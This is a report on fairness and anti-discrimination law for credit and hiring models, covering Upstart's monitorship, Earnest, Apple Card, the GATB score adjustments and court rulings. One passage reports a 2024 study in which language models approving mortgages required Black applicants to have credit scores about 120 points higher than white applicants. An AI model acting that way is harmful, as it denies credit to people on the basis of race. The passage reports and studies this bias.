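In 2014 Upstart launched an online platform that uses machine learning to assess personal loans for partner banks. Its model has more than 1,500 inputs, including education and employment, and the company's stated aim was to reach people with short credit histories. Upstart reported to the CFPB that the model approved 27% more applicants than a traditional one would, at interest rates 16% lower, and that every racial and ethnic group tested gained by a similar amount. Upstart built the traditional model itself for the comparison, and the CFPB did not replicate the results.

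In February 2020 the Student Borrower Protection Center, an advocacy group, accused Upstart of "educational redlining". It had asked for loan quotes for a 24-year-old New Yorker, changing the college but not the job, income or savings. On a $30,000 loan, a graduate of Howard University, a historically Black institution, would have paid $3,499 more than a graduate of New York University. A graduate of New Mexico State, which has many Hispanic students, would have paid $1,724 more.

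Upstart replied that the Center had collected 26 quotes over two and a half months, and that both Upstart's model and the credit report behind the quotes had changed during that time. It attributed about half of the differences to those changes and said the Howard graduate had done better than about half of the other hypothetical applicants. The Center denied that any relevant change in the credit score had affected its results.

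Upstart told a group of senators that it sorted about 2,700 colleges into eight tiers, mainly by their students' average entrance test scores, and that over 95% of historically Black colleges were in the bottom half. Information about a borrower's college may help a lender when the borrower has little credit history, but using it also means judging the borrower by classmates' test scores.

Upstart then stopped using test scores and grouped colleges by their graduates' incomes. For colleges where at least 80% of students belonged to one racial minority, it compared graduates' incomes with the average for such colleges. If that average was $40,000 and the average elsewhere was $50,000, a minority-serving college whose graduates earned $44,000 would count the same as another college whose graduates earned $55,000. Upstart made these changes before any independent testing, so the effect of the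 version that prompted the complaint remains unknown.

In December 2020 Upstart, the Center and the NAACP Legal Defense Fund appointed Relman Colfax as an independent monitor. Under their agreement (NAACP Legal Defense Fund, 2020), the monitor would look for less discriminatory alternatives that "maintain the Model's predictiveness", though nobody had defined "maintain". Upstart promised to adopt the monitor's recommendations.

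#### What the monitor found

According to Relman Colfax's *Fair Lending Monitorship of Upstart Network's Lending Model* (2021), Upstart's model predicts the chances that an applicant will default or repay early, and a second program turns these into an interest rate. If the rate is above every eligible bank's maximum, Upstart rejects the applicant.

The monitor estimated applicants' race and found an impact ratio for Black applicants below 0.90, the monitor's threshold for concern. Women had a smaller disadvantage. No single input looked like a close stand-in for race, but the tests could not rule out that the model was combining several inputs into a stand-in. According to National Mortgage News' *Upstart says it's improving AI models after report finds race approval disparities*, Upstart called the approval gap "an industry-wide challenge driven by decades of racial inequities", thereby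 blaming real differences in applicants' circumstances.

The monitor then trained many alternatives with different inputs and settings, and discussed two of them in detail in Relman Colfax's *Fair Lending Monitorship of Upstart Network’s Lending Model* (2022). The results below are relative to Upstart's model:

| | Model 2 | Model 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Prediction error | 4.8 points higher | 15.3 points higher |
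| Impact ratio for Black applicants | Improved | Improved to at least 0.90 |
| Loan offers that borrowers accept | 3.7% more | 10.5% more |
| Expected profit for banks and investors | 3.6% lower | 12.2% lower |

The points come from Upstart's own confidential error measure, so outsiders cannot work out how many wrong lending decisions they represent. The profit figures assume that Upstart's model is right about everyone's risk, so almost any model that disagrees with it will look worse. In a check on older loans, all three models predicted too many defaults, but Model 4 overpredicted the least.

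Upstart's measure covers early repayment as well as default, because a borrower who pays off a loan early costs investors interest. Model 2 predicted default essentially as well as Upstart's model, so the accuracy it lost was presumably mostly in predicting early repayment. That loss has little to do with the usual worry that fairness means lending to people who cannot afford the loans. Model 4 did raise that worry, because it missed more of the borrowers who defaulted, although it wrongly flagged fewer good borrowers.

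#### How much accuracy a lender must give up

The monitor reasoned that nobody knows exactly how a model will perform on new applicants. It calculated that the average error of Upstart's model could easily vary by 10 points either way by chance, and proposed that Upstart accept any less discriminatory model whose error fell within that range, which included Model 2 but not Model 4.

The monitor also tested how models performed on later loans, after training a baseline model and a less discriminatory alternative on about four years of lending up to December 2018. On other loans from the same years, the alternative's error was 8.9 points higher than the baseline's. On loans from early 2019, the difference was only 0.4 points, and the alternative did better in two of five subsets. This suggests that small advantages in development may not last. However, the models were not fully independent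 of the later data, because the monitor had used some of it to decide which inputs to drop. The test also covered only people whom Upstart had approved.

Upstart updated its model before the analysis was finished, so the monitor asked it to apply the method to future versions. Upstart refused to accept the 10-point allowance, arguing that the method would reduce the model's accuracy unacceptably. The company depends on outside investors, who care a great deal about accurate predictions. The two sides were still deadlocked when the monitorship ended in March 2024.

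Invented numbers can illustrate the statistical disagreement. Suppose that Upstart's model has errors of 80, 90, 100, 110 and 120 in five tests, and that an alternative's error is 5 points higher in each. Upstart would compare the two models test by test and conclude that the alternative is reliably worse. The monitor would look at how much the first model's average could vary by chance, about 7 points, and conclude that a 5-point difference is too small to matter.

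Upstart's method is better for deciding which model is more accurate. But a lender can be sure that a difference exists even when it is unimportant, and the legal test for an alternative is whether it still meets the lender's needs. The monitor's range is also a poor measure of importance, because it shrinks as the lender runs more tests. With the 15 tests that Upstart normally uses, the range would have been closer to 5 points than 10, and Model 2 would only just have qualified. A threshold based on money would make more sense. Upstart already had something like one, since it usually replaced its model only for an improvement of at least 1 point. This suggests that it would consider a difference of 4.8 points important, but also that it could hardly object to an alternative that was half a point less accurate.

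In Relman Colfax's *Fair Lending Monitorship of Upstart Network’s Lending Model* (2024), the monitor warned that a lender that insists on equal accuracy will "rarely if ever" adopt a fairer model. Developers tune the original model to do as well as possible on the chosen measure, so alternatives usually do a little worse. The monitor found such losses common in practice, which casts doubt on the claim by Black and colleagues that an equally accurate alternative almost always exists. The monitor knew of lenders that tolerated larger losses, such as 5% on a standard accuracy measure.

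Upstart adopted most of the other recommendations, including testing before every update and searching for alternatives whenever an impact ratio falls below 0.90. It said it had developed a better search method but, because of the cost, would use it mainly when the ratio was below 0.80. It also proposed a special purpose credit program with lower rates for disadvantaged applicants, identified by neighbourhood, but the other parties declined to endorse the program. No court has decided how much accuracy a lender in Upstart's position must give up.

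### Models that did not learn from repayment

Some credit models have never been trained on repayment records. In July 2025 the student lender Earnest agreed to pay Massachusetts $2.5 million in a settlement (Massachusetts Attorney General's Office, *AG Campbell Announces $2.5 Million Settlement With Student Loan Lender*, 2025). Until September 2017 its model for refinancing student loans had included the average default rate at the applicant's college. The state alleged that this penalised Black and Hispanic applicants more often than white ones. New York's attorney general had compared the practice to redlining in 2007, and a federal regulator made the lender Sallie Mae stop it in 2014.

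A college's default rate reflects what borrowers actually did, and it may well help predict whether a graduate will repay. But the Massachusetts Attorney General's Office's *Assurance of Discontinuance* alleges that people at Earnest chose the model's inputs and weights because they expected them to predict default, and had no firm procedures for checking whether they did. Until 2018, Earnest's staff could override the model, for example to give better terms to someone with a job at a top law firm. Earnest later designed another model at least partly to replicate its earlier decisions, much as Franglen had done at St George's. The state said the company never tested its models for disparate impact.

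Earnest denied breaking the law but agreed in a settlement to test its models every year and to keep records of each applicant's data, the model's prediction and, for loans it made, the repayment history. The settlement does not establish whether Earnest would have won if it had proved that college default rates predict repayment.

Language models can also produce racial gaps in approvals without using a lender's repayment records. In 2024 Donald Bowen and colleagues gave several models real mortgage applications to which they had added a race and a credit score. Black applicants needed scores about 120 points higher than white applicants to have the same chance of approval. Because the applications were otherwise identical, differences in finances cannot explain this gap. Telling a model to be unbiased almost eliminated it. Newer models may behave differently.

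### Apple Card and the federal examinations

In November 2019 the software developer David Heinemeier Hansson complained that Apple Card had given him a credit limit 20 times his wife's, although they filed joint tax returns. Chien and colleagues group the case with others in which an algorithm allegedly used a protected trait directly. New York's Department of Financial Services examined data on nearly 400,000 applicants in the state and reported in March 2021 that it had found no unlawful discrimination by Goldman Sachs, the bank that issued the card. Men and women with similar credit histories generally got similar results.

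The department explained that spouses who share money do not necessarily share a credit history. Someone who only uses a partner's card may have much less credit history on file than the partner who owns the account. This is a good explanation for the different limits, but it also means the bank's data could underestimate some women's ability to repay.

The findings on Apple Card and Upstart are compatible because the investigators made different comparisons. New York's investigators compared people with similar credit histories. Relman Colfax compared all Black applicants with all white applicants, because adjusting for credit history would have meant assuming that the lender was justified in using it.

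In January 2025 the CFPB published the results of its own examinations in a special edition of *Supervisory Highlights* (2025). Orrick (2025) reports that examiners found worse outcomes for Black and Hispanic credit card applicants than for white ones, and thought the way lenders developed or used their models might be partly responsible. Examiners also used openly available software to build alternative models, some of which appeared to reduce disparities while predicting about as well. The bureau did not say how large the improvements were, so its findings do not show how much accuracy a lender would have to give up.

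The Upstart monitor had asked regulators for guidance on this question. Lenders had little time to act on the bureau's answer, which came out on the last Friday before the change of administration, as industry lawyers point out in Troutman's *The FinReg Frontier*. The bureau has since removed disparate impact from its credit rules.

### What better data would change

Better data would help most with thin files. Rent payments, utility bills and bank balances can show that someone manages money well even if they have never had a loan. If such data made scores equally precise for everyone, Blattner and Nelson's estimates suggest that about half of the disparity in mortgage approvals would disappear. No single source of data is likely to achieve that, partly because defaults by people with clean records may always be harder to predict in some groups. Some applicants would be worse off because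 the added data could show that they had missed rent payments.

Lenders could approve a random sample of the applicants they would otherwise reject and see which ones repay. They could also randomly offer slightly different interest rates to similar borrowers and see how many defaults the higher rates cause. These experiments would help borrowers only if lenders acted on the results, for example by lowering rates that cause defaults.

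Better data would not remove the disparity that comes from unequal savings. Someone with $500 in the bank is more likely to miss a payment after losing two weeks' wages than someone with $10,000. Such data might increase the disparity, as machine learning did in the mortgage study by Fuster and colleagues, because lenders could identify borrowers with little savings more precisely.

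## Whether it is lawful to correct a model by race or sex

When better data leaves a disparity in place, a lender or employer may want to correct its model directly. To do so, it has to know its applicants' race or sex at some stage, even if only to check the results. American law may forbid it to act on that information, and the risk depends on how directly race or sex affects each applicant's result. From least exposed to most, a firm can:

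1. measure the disparity by comparing how often its model accepts each group;
2. choose among race-blind models partly because one of them has less disparity;
3. use race or sex while training a model, for example to reweight the labels, but not when scoring applicants;
4. set different thresholds for different groups, or adjust their scores.

The law is clearest on adjusted scores, because a federal agency adjusted them for years before Congress banned the practice.

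### The General Aptitude Test Battery

State employment offices used the General Aptitude Test Battery (GATB) to decide which jobseekers to refer to employers. By 1991, about 30 state agencies were giving it to some 600,000 people a year, according to the Los Angeles Times' *U.S. Officials to Spend $6 Million on Study of Controversial Job Test*. Black and Hispanic applicants scored lower on average. In 1981 the US Employment Service, part of the Labor Department, introduced within-group scoring, which ranked each applicant only against others in the same group (Black, Hispanic or everyone else). For one family of jobs, a Black applicant with a raw score of 283 and a white applicant with a raw score of 327 both received a 70, according to the National Academies' *Recommendations for Referral and Score Reporting*.

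Employers saw the 70 but not the applicant's group or the size of the adjustment. Applicants could be misled too. Reason's *Civil Rights* (1991) describes a Virginia jobseeker named Holman, whose handout said a score of 50 meant doing better than 49% of people nationwide.

In 1986 William Bradford Reynolds, who ran the Justice Department's Civil Rights Division, challenged within-group scoring as racial discrimination. The Labor Department disagreed. The National Academies' *Issues in Equity and Law* traces the disagreement to two different ideas of equality. A National Research Council committee reported on the dispute in 1989 and recommended continuing some form of score adjustment.

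The committee did not claim that the test was biased against Black workers. If anything, the scores slightly overestimated how well supervisors would rate them. Its argument was that the test was weak, with an average correlation of only about 0.3 with supervisors' ratings. A weak test rejects many people who would do the job well, and a larger share of the good workers in a lower-scoring group will be among them. The committee illustrated this with 136 carpenters who were already on the job:

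| | White | Black |
|---|---|---|
| Good worker, passed the test | 60 | 8 |
| Good worker, failed the test | 11 | 8 |
| Poor worker, passed the test | 9 | 5 |
| Poor worker, failed the test | 11 | 24 |

The test would have rejected 15% of the good white carpenters and half of the good Black ones. But among the carpenters who failed, 50% of the white ones were good, compared with 25% of the Black ones, so by that measure the test was unfair to whites. Researchers rediscovered this conflict between precision and error rates 27 years later in the COMPAS dispute.

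To give equally good workers the same distribution of scores, the service would have to add to each minority score

(1 − r²) × gap in average test scores

where r is the correlation between scores and performance. If the groups' average scores are one standard deviation apart and r is 0.3, their expected performance differs by only 0.3 standard deviations. Among workers who perform equally well, the gap in scores is still 0.91 standard deviations, so within-group scoring, which removes the whole gap, is nearly the right correction. A perfect test would need none.

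The committee estimated that if the service referred the top 20% of majority applicants by raw score, it would refer only 4% of minority applicants. With either adjustment, it would refer 19–20% of minority applicants, and the correlation between scores and performance would fall from 0.22 to 0.20. This loss would be small for an employer that hires one applicant in three, but larger for one choosing among 10 or 20 good candidates. If the test overestimated Black workers' performance, the correlation would fall more, from 0.23 to 0.18.

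The committee partly admitted a problem with the argument, which is that a weak test wrongly rejects low scorers of every race. Of the 19 good carpenters who failed, 11 were white, and adjusting scores by race would not have helped them. The committee also had to assume that the supervisors' ratings were right.

The Labor Department suspended the adjustments as the controversy grew, and Congress banned them in the Civil Rights Act of 1991. Under the act, an employer may not adjust scores on employment tests, use different cutoffs or "otherwise alter the results" because of race, colour, religion, sex or national origin. The ban has no exception for adjustments that make a test more accurate.

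The ban almost certainly rules out group thresholds in hiring. In the earlier example, the employer raised group B's scores, or lowered B's threshold, to make up for raters who had marked down 30% of B's good applicants. Either correction would probably be illegal even if the employer could prove that the raters had done this. With the same proof, however, the employer could replace the ratings with a better measure of performance and score everyone by one formula.

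The ban applies only to employment, but the Equal Credit Opportunity Act separately forbids lenders to treat applicants differently by race or sex.

### Ricci and the timing of a change

An employer that replaces its whole model isn't obviously adjusting anyone's score. The Supreme Court considered something similar in *Ricci v. DeStefano* (2009). New Haven gave its firefighters two promotion exams in 2003. On the lieutenant exam, 58% of white candidates and 32% of Black candidates passed, an impact ratio of about 0.54. No Black candidate scored high enough on either exam for an immediate promotion. The city feared a disparate impact suit and threw out the results, and a group of white firefighters and one Hispanic firefighter sued.

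The Court ruled for them by five votes to four. Justice Anthony Kennedy wrote that the city had rejected the results because of race, which is disparate treatment. An employer can justify this only if it has a "strong basis in evidence" for believing that it would otherwise be liable for disparate impact. The law firm Ogletree Deakins (2009) stressed Kennedy's point that fear of a lawsuit is not enough. Failing the four-fifths rule is not enough either. The employer also needs strong evidence that the test was not job related, or that the employer had refused an equally valid alternative with less disparity.

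The National Association of Scholars' *The Score* points out that Kennedy drew on the 1991 ban. He reasoned that if an employer cannot rescore a test by race, it also cannot discard the test to get a better racial balance, unless it has that strong basis. One witness had suggested giving the oral part of the exam more weight. Kennedy thought that changing the weights after the city had seen the results might itself violate the ban, even though the new weights would have applied to everyone.

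*Ricci* weighs against an employer that wants to rescore applicants with a different model because it dislikes the racial pattern in the results. But Justice Kennedy also wrote that an employer may consider, before giving a test, how to design it so that people of every race have a fair opportunity. A developer that compares models on old records, before any new applicant has applied, is arguably designing a test. Courts also have a reason to read *Ricci* narrowly, because the firefighters had studied for months for an exam whose results the city then discarded.

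Evidence of label bias could also help an employer meet the *Ricci* standard. Suppose an employer in the A and B example wants to switch models midway through a hiring round. Its impact ratio of 0.70 would not justify the change. But if the work trial described earlier showed that the raters had missed many good applicants in B and hardly any in A, the employer would have real evidence that the ratings were a poor basis for validating its model.

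### The Harvard ruling

In *Students for Fair Admissions v. Harvard* (2023), the Supreme Court held that Harvard and the University of North Carolina had broken the law by considering race in admissions. Chief Justice John Roberts wrote that because places are limited, favoring some applicants for their race disadvantages others. He also wrote that the universities' goals were too vague for a court to measure and that their programs had no end point. Applicants may still write about how race has affected their lives, but universities must judge them as individuals.

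A university would plainly violate this ruling if it ranked Black and white applicants separately, as Kleinberg and colleagues did in their simulation. It would very probably also violate the ruling if it used race as a model input only to predict college grades better. The model would make different predictions for applicants of different races with the same school record, and greater accuracy would be unlikely to excuse that. The university would have to accept a less accurate model, as the employers in *Manhart* and *Norris* did.

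The rules on sex are somewhat looser in admissions. Courts apply a less demanding constitutional test to sex than to race. Title IX does not cover admissions to private undergraduate colleges, so these colleges can consider sex in ways that employers generally cannot.

The Harvard ruling did not decide what private employers may do under Title VII. In 1979 and 1987 the Supreme Court had allowed some voluntary plans that favoured underrepresented workers. The Office of Legal Counsel suggested in June 2026 that later rulings may have fatally weakened those precedents. In one of those later rulings, *Ames v. Ohio Department of Youth Services* (2025), the Court held that members of a majority group need no extra evidence to bring a disparate treatment claim, so a white or male applicant can challenge a race- or sex-based correction on the same terms as anyone else.

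### Neutral rules chosen for their effects

A firm that chooses among race-blind models never gives the model anyone's race. The closest court cases so far concern selective public schools that changed their admissions rules to admit a more diverse class.

In 2020 the school board of Fairfax County, Virginia, dropped the entrance test for Thomas Jefferson High School for Science and Technology and set aside places for top students from every middle school. Application readers did not know applicants' race. The Asian American share of offers fell from 73% to 54%, which was still above their share of applicants, about 49%. A federal judge ruled in 2022 that the board had engaged in "racial balancing", according to Supreme Today's *Racial Diversity in Admissions*, but an appeals court reversed the decision.

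The Supreme Court declined to review the case in February 2024. Justices Samuel Alito and Clarence Thomas dissented, and Alito wrote that the appeals court had allowed intentional discrimination "so long as it is not too severe" (Insurance Journal, 2024). That December, the Court also declined to hear a challenge to Boston's exam schools, again with two justices dissenting (Walsh, 2024, *High Court Won't Review School Admissions Policy That Sought to Boost Diversity*).

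On October 19, 2026, the Supreme Court agreed to hear *Association for Education Fairness v. Montgomery County Board of Education* (2026). The Maryland county fills its selective middle-school programs by a lottery among the top students at each school. Mark and Orellana Hernandez (2026), in *Supreme Court to hear case challenging admissions criteria*, report that the number of Asian American students fell sharply after the county switched to this system. The Court will decide whether the plaintiffs must show that their group received less than its share of the applicant pool, as the appeals court required in the Fairfax case. Appeals courts disagree, according to Bloomberg Law's *US Law Week Feb. 2026 Circuit Split Review* (2026), and some require only proof that the policy harmed the individual student. The last main brief is due on January 19, 2027, so a decision is likely by that summer.

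In the earlier example of a model search, whether group A was harmed depends on the comparison. The employer replaced a model that accepted 50% of group A and 35% of group B with one that accepted 46% and 39%. With 1,000 applicants in each group, group A's acceptances fell from 500 to 460, out of a total of 850 under both models. Group A made up half of the applicants but still received 54% of the places, so its members could not show harm under the Fairfax test. If the old model is the baseline, they lost 40 places.

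The Montgomery case concerns a public body and the Constitution, so the ruling will not directly bind private employers. Law360's *Justices Poised To Scrutinize Bias Test Disfavored By Trump* suggests it could still affect employment law. If the plaintiffs win, they will still have to prove that the county acted because of race. The question before the Court does not cover whether wanting a smaller disparity is a discriminatory purpose, which is what a firm choosing among models most needs to know.

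### Race in training but not in use

Crystal Yang and Will Dobbie proposed in 2020 that developers use race when training a model to keep other inputs from acting as proxies for it. In one of their methods, the developer includes race when fitting the model and then gives every applicant the same value for race when scoring them.

Suppose that racial groups A and B are the same size and equally able, but raters score everyone in B 10 points too low. Distance from work has no effect on performance, but 80% of B live far away, compared with 20% of A. A model trained on distance but not race will deduct 6 points from anyone who lives far away, because most of those people are in B. It will score B 3.6 points below A on average. If the developer includes race in training, the model attributes the whole 10 points to race and none to distance. The developer can then remove the disparity by giving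 everyone the same value for race when scoring them, and two applicants with the same record will always get the same score.

Yang and Dobbie tested their methods on pretrial decisions in New York City and found that judges following them would detain substantially fewer Black defendants than judges following commonly used algorithms. But in the example, the method would remove the 10-point difference even if it were real and the other inputs didn't explain it, because the method can't distinguish biased labels from accurate ones.

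American courts do not appear to have ruled on a model that used race only in training. An opponent could argue that the developer changed applicants' results because of race, since applicants in A who live nearby would have ranked higher without the correction. A defender could answer that no applicant's score depends on their own race. The 1991 ban does not clearly settle this. According to teaching notes in Portland State University's *Personnel Selection, Placement, and Classification*, the ban targets score adjustments made after the fact solely to remove a disparity, and is otherwise open to interpretation.

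Pauline Kim, a law professor, argued in 2022 that removing bias in this way does not classify anyone by race, so courts should not apply strict scrutiny, the test that almost no racial classification survives. Daniel Ho and Alice Xiang were less optimistic in 2020, expecting courts to treat most fairness methods as affirmative action. They looked for a legal justification for these methods in government contracting cases, which allowed numerical preferences for minority-owned firms when a government had evidence of its own past discrimination. On this view, a developer would have to measure how much of a disparity its organisation had caused and correct only that much.

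Their approach suits an institution like St George's, whose program contained an explicit penalty. It is less attractive to an ordinary employer, because evidence strong enough to justify the correction would also help rejected applicants sue. Yang and Dobbie's method seems easier to defend than reweighting, because an employer that gives everyone the same value for race can say it is removing race's influence. An employer that reweights is using race to make acceptances in B more likely, since it gives extra weight to positive labels in B.

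### The equal protection argument

The Trump administration argues that the government may not require companies to reduce disparities. The Justice Department made this equal protection argument against Colorado in the xAI case, and the Office of Legal Counsel applied it to Title VII. The Constitution forbids the government to discriminate by race without an exceptionally strong reason. The office reasoned that the government therefore may not pressure private employers to discriminate either, and it believes that holding them liable for disparities creates that pressure.

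Justice Antonin Scalia had made this argument in *Ricci*, where he predicted a "war" between disparate impact and equal protection. The office also relied on *Louisiana v. Callais*, a voting rights case from April 2026. Congress had amended the Voting Rights Act in 1982 so that plaintiffs could challenge discriminatory results without proving intent. In *Callais* the Supreme Court held that the circumstances must still support a strong inference of intentional discrimination. The office wants courts to read Title VII the same way, so that disparities count only as evidence of hidden intent. Three days after its Title VII opinion, the office issued another, which concluded that the Equal Credit Opportunity Act creates no disparate impact liability.

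The Supreme Court has not decided whether Title VII's disparate impact rules are constitutional, and it expressly left the question open in *Ricci*. In *Inclusive Communities*, it warned that liability based on statistics alone would raise serious constitutional questions. In a June 2026 voting case, a majority referred to "our colorblind Constitution".

Kim and Olatunde Johnson argue in a reply to the office that Title VII does not require racial proportionality, because an employer can justify a disparity. They add that the office gave no evidence that the law forces employers to discriminate. Their abstract appears in Legal Theory Blog's *Kim & Johnson on the Constitutionality of Disparate Impact* (2026). The criticism is fair, since the office's main example is New Haven, which lost because existing law already prohibited the behaviour that the office fears.

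But Kim and Johnson's reply works best if employers have lawful ways to reduce a disparity, and a strict colour-blind reading could remove many of them. Banks, Charles and colleagues (2026), in *Antidiscrimination Law in an AI-Pervaded World*, describe an employer that finds its screening model favours white applicants, then either retrains it on reweighted data or adopts a less accurate model with a smaller gap. They warn that a court applying the reasoning of *Ricci* and *Callais* could call either step racial discrimination, even if no law required the employer to act. They think the Constitution should not be read this way, but they see the Court moving in that direction.

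Their example is hard for the employer to defend because it gives up accuracy for racial balance. An employer that replaces a bad label is in a stronger position. The hospital that used cost to predict medical need had a good reason to predict illness instead, whatever the race of its patients, so a court would have trouble finding a racial purpose.

Measuring a disparity should be lawful even on the administration's view, because the Office of Legal Counsel accepts statistics as evidence of intentional discrimination, and producing those statistics requires counting people by race. Even so, Bloomberg Law's *DOJ Unintentional Bias Memo Confounds Employers on Hiring Tests* (2026) reported that the office's opinion could complicate employers' decisions about whether to keep testing for disparities. An employer that measures a gap and then changes its model leaves a record that a rejected white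 applicant could use in court. If it stops measuring, it may never find out that its labels are biased, and a rejected Black applicant can still sue it under Title VII.
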